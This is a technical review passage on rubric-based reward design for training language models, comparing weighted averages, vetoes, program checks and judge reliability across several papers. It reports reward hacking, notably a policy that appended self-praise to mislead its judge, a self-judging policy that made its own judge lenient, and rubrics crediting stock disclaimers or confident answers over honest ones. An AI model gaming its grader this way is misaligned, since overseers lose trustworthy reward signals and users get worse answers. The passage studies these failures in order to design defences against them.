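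| Method | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Weighted average, with a weight of 9 on the warning | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Warning and referral to a pharmacist count as one item | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Veto by the warning | 0.58 | 0 |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses the term "conjunctive grouping" for counting two criteria as one item, so that a response earns credit only if it meets both. All-or-nothing scoring applies the same rule to the whole rubric. This stops any criterion from making up for another, but in this case the reward does not favor the safe answer.

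An all-or-nothing reward also makes false rejections more likely, because the judge can reject a response by missing a single criterion that it met. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026, *Soft-SVeRL*) found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, recognised about 87% of the constraints that a response met. If a judge missed 13% of met criteria and its errors were independent, it would accept a response that met all five criteria only about half the time. If only one criterion could veto the reward, that response would lose its reward about 13% of the time.

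*CARE* (2026) writes the veto as a product:

$$r_{\text{veto}}(y)=r(y)\prod_{k\in\text{veto criteria}} s_k(y)$$

If a response fails one veto criterion, the product is zero, whatever the response earned elsewhere. *CARE* reserves the veto for criteria that it adds against reward hacking, and leaves quality criteria in the average. It cites similar rewards in earlier work, including the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), from Ant Group. *CARE* claims that a veto makes hacking "categorically unprofitable", but this is true only of hacks that the judge detects.

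Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to fixed points for a different reason. Points reflect how much a criterion should matter, but not how well it separates the responses being judged. Their method treats the verdicts as evidence about a single hidden quality and predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination (how sharply it separates better responses from worse ones). Better weights may reduce noise, but in the standard model of this type the quality estimate still depends on a weighted sum of the verdicts, so enough easy criteria can outweigh an essential one.

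### A policy that praised its own answers

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with an all-or-nothing reward from a judge. Early in the experiments, the policy began adding remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which misled the judge into accepting responses it should have rejected.

The researchers first trained a better judge on verdicts from human experts. Its agreement with people, measured by F1, rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 on the same test. They also added two criteria to every rubric: the response must be free of artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and its last sentence must be complete. Because the reward requires every criterion to be met, a response that fails either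 one gets no reward.

The full method raised the share of responses that met every criterion on the AdvancedIF test from 51.4% to 58.1%. The score on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, rose from 37.4% to 40.3%. The score on IFEval, the older test of checkable instructions, went from 89.9% to 90.0%. o3-mini graded AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, so any habit the model learned in training that o3-mini wrongly credited would also have raised those scores.

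He and colleagues write that the added criteria "fully address" the self-praise, but they tested this only qualitatively and print one example, in which a user asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model trained without the two criteria explained how its jokes met the requirements, then printed the whole set again. The model trained with them wrote five jokes and stopped. The paper does not report how often either model praised itself. The fix also relies on the judge to notice the kind of text that had misled it.

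A second example, meant to show the benefit of the better judge, also shows why programs should still check whatever they can. The prompt allowed five exclamation marks in a party invitation. The policy trained with the original judge produced a long, confused attempt to count them. The policy trained with the better judge wrote a clean invitation but used ten exclamation marks, an error that a program would have caught with very little computation.

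The researchers also compared three rewards on AdvancedIF. Rewarding only responses that met every criterion led to an average score of 58.1%, and rewarding the fraction of criteria met led to 53.6%. The published average for an equal mixture of the two is 55.7%, but its three component scores average 52.8%, so at least one of those figures is wrong. AdvancedIF counts only responses that meet every criterion, which favours a policy trained with the all-or-nothing reward. The result is weak evidence about advice or writing, where a response can be useful without meeting every criterion.

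Partial credit can also work well. Dash and colleagues rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for the fraction of criteria it met, which raised its IFEval score from 73.9% to 85.0%. They show mathematically that if the judge's errors are independent, averaging *K* verdicts limits the variance from the judge to 1/(4*K*). With five criteria, the limit is 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a single verdict on the whole response. Averaging helps less if the judge tends to make the same mistake on several criteria. Another drawback of partial credit is that incomplete responses earn reward.

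### Criteria written before training

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines all three kinds of score. Before training, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt. A smaller model extracts requirements such as word counts and forbidden phrases, then turns them into short programs. The same criteria therefore apply to every response to a prompt, and the policy cannot influence them.

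During training, one judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and separately gives the response an overall score from 0 to 10. With the rubric score *s*_r, the share of programs passed *s*_c and the rescaled overall score *s*_g all between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha\,s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

For prompts without checkable requirements, the formula leaves out *s*_c and divides by 1 + α. The weight α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps. The researchers reason that early responses differ widely in general quality, while later ones differ more in the details that the rubric and programs check.

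No score takes priority over another in this formula. A response that fails its only program check loses a third of the maximum reward at the start of training and half of it at the end. Its other scores, if high, can make up for the loss. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not resolve severe disagreement between the scores.

In the warfarin example, the falling weight on the overall score can make such a disagreement worse. Suppose the overall score reflects the danger, with 0.6 for the safe answer, A, and 0.1 for the dangerous one, B. At the start of training, A receives a total reward of 0.73 and B receives 0.59. By the end, the overall score no longer counts, so A receives 0.79 and B receives 0.83. B would overtake A at about step 667, because the only score that reflected the danger had lost most of its weight. Sending such cases to a stronger judge, or withholding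 the update, would avoid this.

Across four models, training with this reward raised the average over five tests by between 4.7 and 8.7 points. GPT-4.1 judged three of the five. An ablation with a seven-billion-parameter model changed only the reward:

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork, a learned reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
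| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The programs added 3.5 points on IFEval, which is also scored by programs, and less than a point on WritingBench. The learned reward model did as well as the rubric on writing but slightly lowered the IFEval score. Adding the overall score to the rubric added a point or less on either test. The ablation did not compare the falling weight with a constant one, so it provides no evidence for the schedule.

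A separate test measured how the programs affect the ranking of responses. The researchers took 100 prompts with checkable requirements, fixed 16 responses to each, and scored every group ten times. A response that met fewer requirements outranked one that met more in 14.8% of comparisons without the programs and 3.1% with them. Some of these errors remained because the programs contribute to an average and do not act as a gate.

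The same test shows how noisy the judge's scores are. When the judge rescored a response, the response's advantage changed sign 18.6% of the time without the programs and 11.8% with them. In those cases, chance determined whether training would encourage or discourage the response. The researchers also left out division by the group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does.

Laboratories appear to use similar mixtures at a larger scale. Weng and colleagues cite the 2026 technical reports on DeepSeek-V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as examples of training with rubric-guided, model-generated or programmatic rewards. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, by contrast, describes training that kept checkable and open-ended prompts in separate stages.

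They also tested Rubicon-Preview, the model that Huang and colleagues trained with their rubrics. It scored 8.6 points higher than its base model on Arena-Hard, a judged test of general requests, but 2.7 points lower on IFEval. Training the same base model with the hybrid reward raised its Arena-Hard score by 7.9 points and its IFEval score by 2.1. The two projects used different data and training settings, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the program checks caused the difference.

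### Adding rules to a reward model

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (OpenAI, 2024) describes an earlier way of combining written rules with a reward model. Researchers specify which responses to an unsafe request should rank highest. In one simplified rule, a short apology with a statement of inability gets 7, each fault such as judgemental language subtracts a point, and a refusal that contains forbidden content gets 1. The method breaks such rules into simple statements that are true or false of a response, then fits the weights of a safety score to the rankings. That score supplements a reward model trained only for helpfulness. A veto requires no fitting, but it cannot reflect degrees of fault.

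Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, automate the writing of rules and do not rank the scores. DeepSeek-R1 explains why one response in a pair is better, extracts general rules from its reasoning, and merges duplicates. During training, a small Llama model checks each response against every rule. The reward is

$$r=r_{\text{model}}+10\,f-7.5$$

before a KL penalty, where *r*_model is the reward model's score and *f* is the fraction of rules that the response follows. The 7.5 cancels out in GRPO. Following a fifth more of the rules adds 2 points, so a difference of 3 points in the reward model's score would outweigh it. A rule about accuracy counts no more than one about tone.

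The trained model won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length, while the best baseline won 16.8%. However, the extracted rules alone do not explain the gain, because the judge's instructions also required a response to be concise before it could satisfy any rule. Without that wording and the factor of 10, the win rate was 14.5%, slightly below the 15.1% for ordinary GRPO.

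The evidence on reward hacking comes from longer runs that made two passes through the data. On the test set from the training data, the win rates of ordinary GRPO and a version with a length penalty began to decline after step 52, while AutoRule's held steady. A GRPO run without rules, but with a stronger KL penalty and a lower learning rate, also held steady. On AlpacaEval, AutoRule finished about 5 percentage points ahead of all the GRPO runs. Each measurement used only 128 examples, so a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The results fit the claim that rules reduce hacking, but they also suggest that slower, more restrained training can prevent some of it.

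### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect judge cannot enforce a criterion that the rubric omits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore separates judge failures from limitations of the rubric, a distinction similar to the previous section's between verifier errors and specification errors. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarises a medical case from Mahmoud and colleagues, apparently from that study. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

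About 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a particular fact. The trained model included more of these facts, but its answers became much less concise and somewhat less accurate. Criteria such as advising the user to consult a healthcare provider also let the policy earn points with a stock disclaimer. In the warfarin example, response B earns three points this way.

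A veto does not solve this problem if the essential criterion also rewards an answer just for containing a statement. An answer could include the bleeding warning and then tell the user to ignore it, so the rubric would need another criterion against contradictory or unsafe advice.

Models that write rubrics can produce ones that reward a confident answer over an honest one. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests these models on questions that the evidence cannot answer, so an honest response has to say so. In one example, a response that confidently gave a probability of 0.0% earned 64 more points than the honest one. This single case was chosen for illustration and does not show how often the problem occurs.

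*RubricArmor* (2026) searches for such gaps before training. It writes a poor response that scores well, then revises the rubric to catch it. The resulting rubrics were 3.12 percentage points more accurate than the strongest baseline on nine sets of human or model preferences, and gave the best training results in 13 of 15 settings. But a language model decides whether each defect is real, so its mistakes can enter the revised rubric.

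### What remains of the order

When a judge applies a veto, the veto depends on the judge's verdict, which may be wrong. In the tests by Dash and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly accepted about 28% of unmet constraints. If a judge made that mistake as often with the bleeding warning, it would credit response B with the warning in about 28% of scorings, and B would then earn full marks and beat A despite the veto. Repeating the judgement and taking a majority vote would reduce random errors, but it would not help if B's wording consistently misled the judge.

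The argument for ranking signals also depends on one being harder to exploit than another. Weng and colleagues use the same model for the rubric and the overall score, so a misleading sentence may raise both. If it does, ranking one score above the other would give little protection. The judge may still be harder to mislead when asked a narrow question than when asked for an overall impression, because it has to find something specific in the response. That seems plausible, but the available comparisons mostly measure accuracy on ordinary responses, not on responses from a policy trained against the judge.

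*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tries to keep the layers distinct. It checks criteria with programs where possible, shows the judge only the evidence needed for each remaining criterion, and handles critical violations such as endless repetition separately. Limiting the evidence could reduce the influence of self-praise, for instance, if the system removed such remarks before the judge checked the advice.

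Experiments by Dash and colleagues suggest that an imperfect judge can work almost as well as a program when the criteria are clear. After 200 training steps, a policy trained with programs scored 87.2% on IFEval, compared with 86.6% when GPT-OSS-120B judged the same known constraints and 84.0% with a checklist written by DeepSeek-R1. In this test, imperfect checklists lowered the score more than the judge's mistakes did. The constraints covered features such as length and keywords, so the result may not hold for judging whether advice is sound.

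The choice of judge mattered more. When the untrained policy served as a fixed judge, the score stayed near its starting value, at 73.8%. When the policy judged itself and the judge changed with training, the score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. Each update could raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, without improving the answers. A veto applied by that judge would have weakened along with every other criterion.

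Training the shared model on labelled judgements and penalising it for accepting doubtful responses prevented the collapse over 100 steps and raised the score to 77.0%. The labelled judgements gave the model a standard that its own rewards could not change. A layered reward made entirely of language models needs a similar outside standard for its top layer, such as regular checks by people, because the formula does not keep that layer's verdicts accurate.
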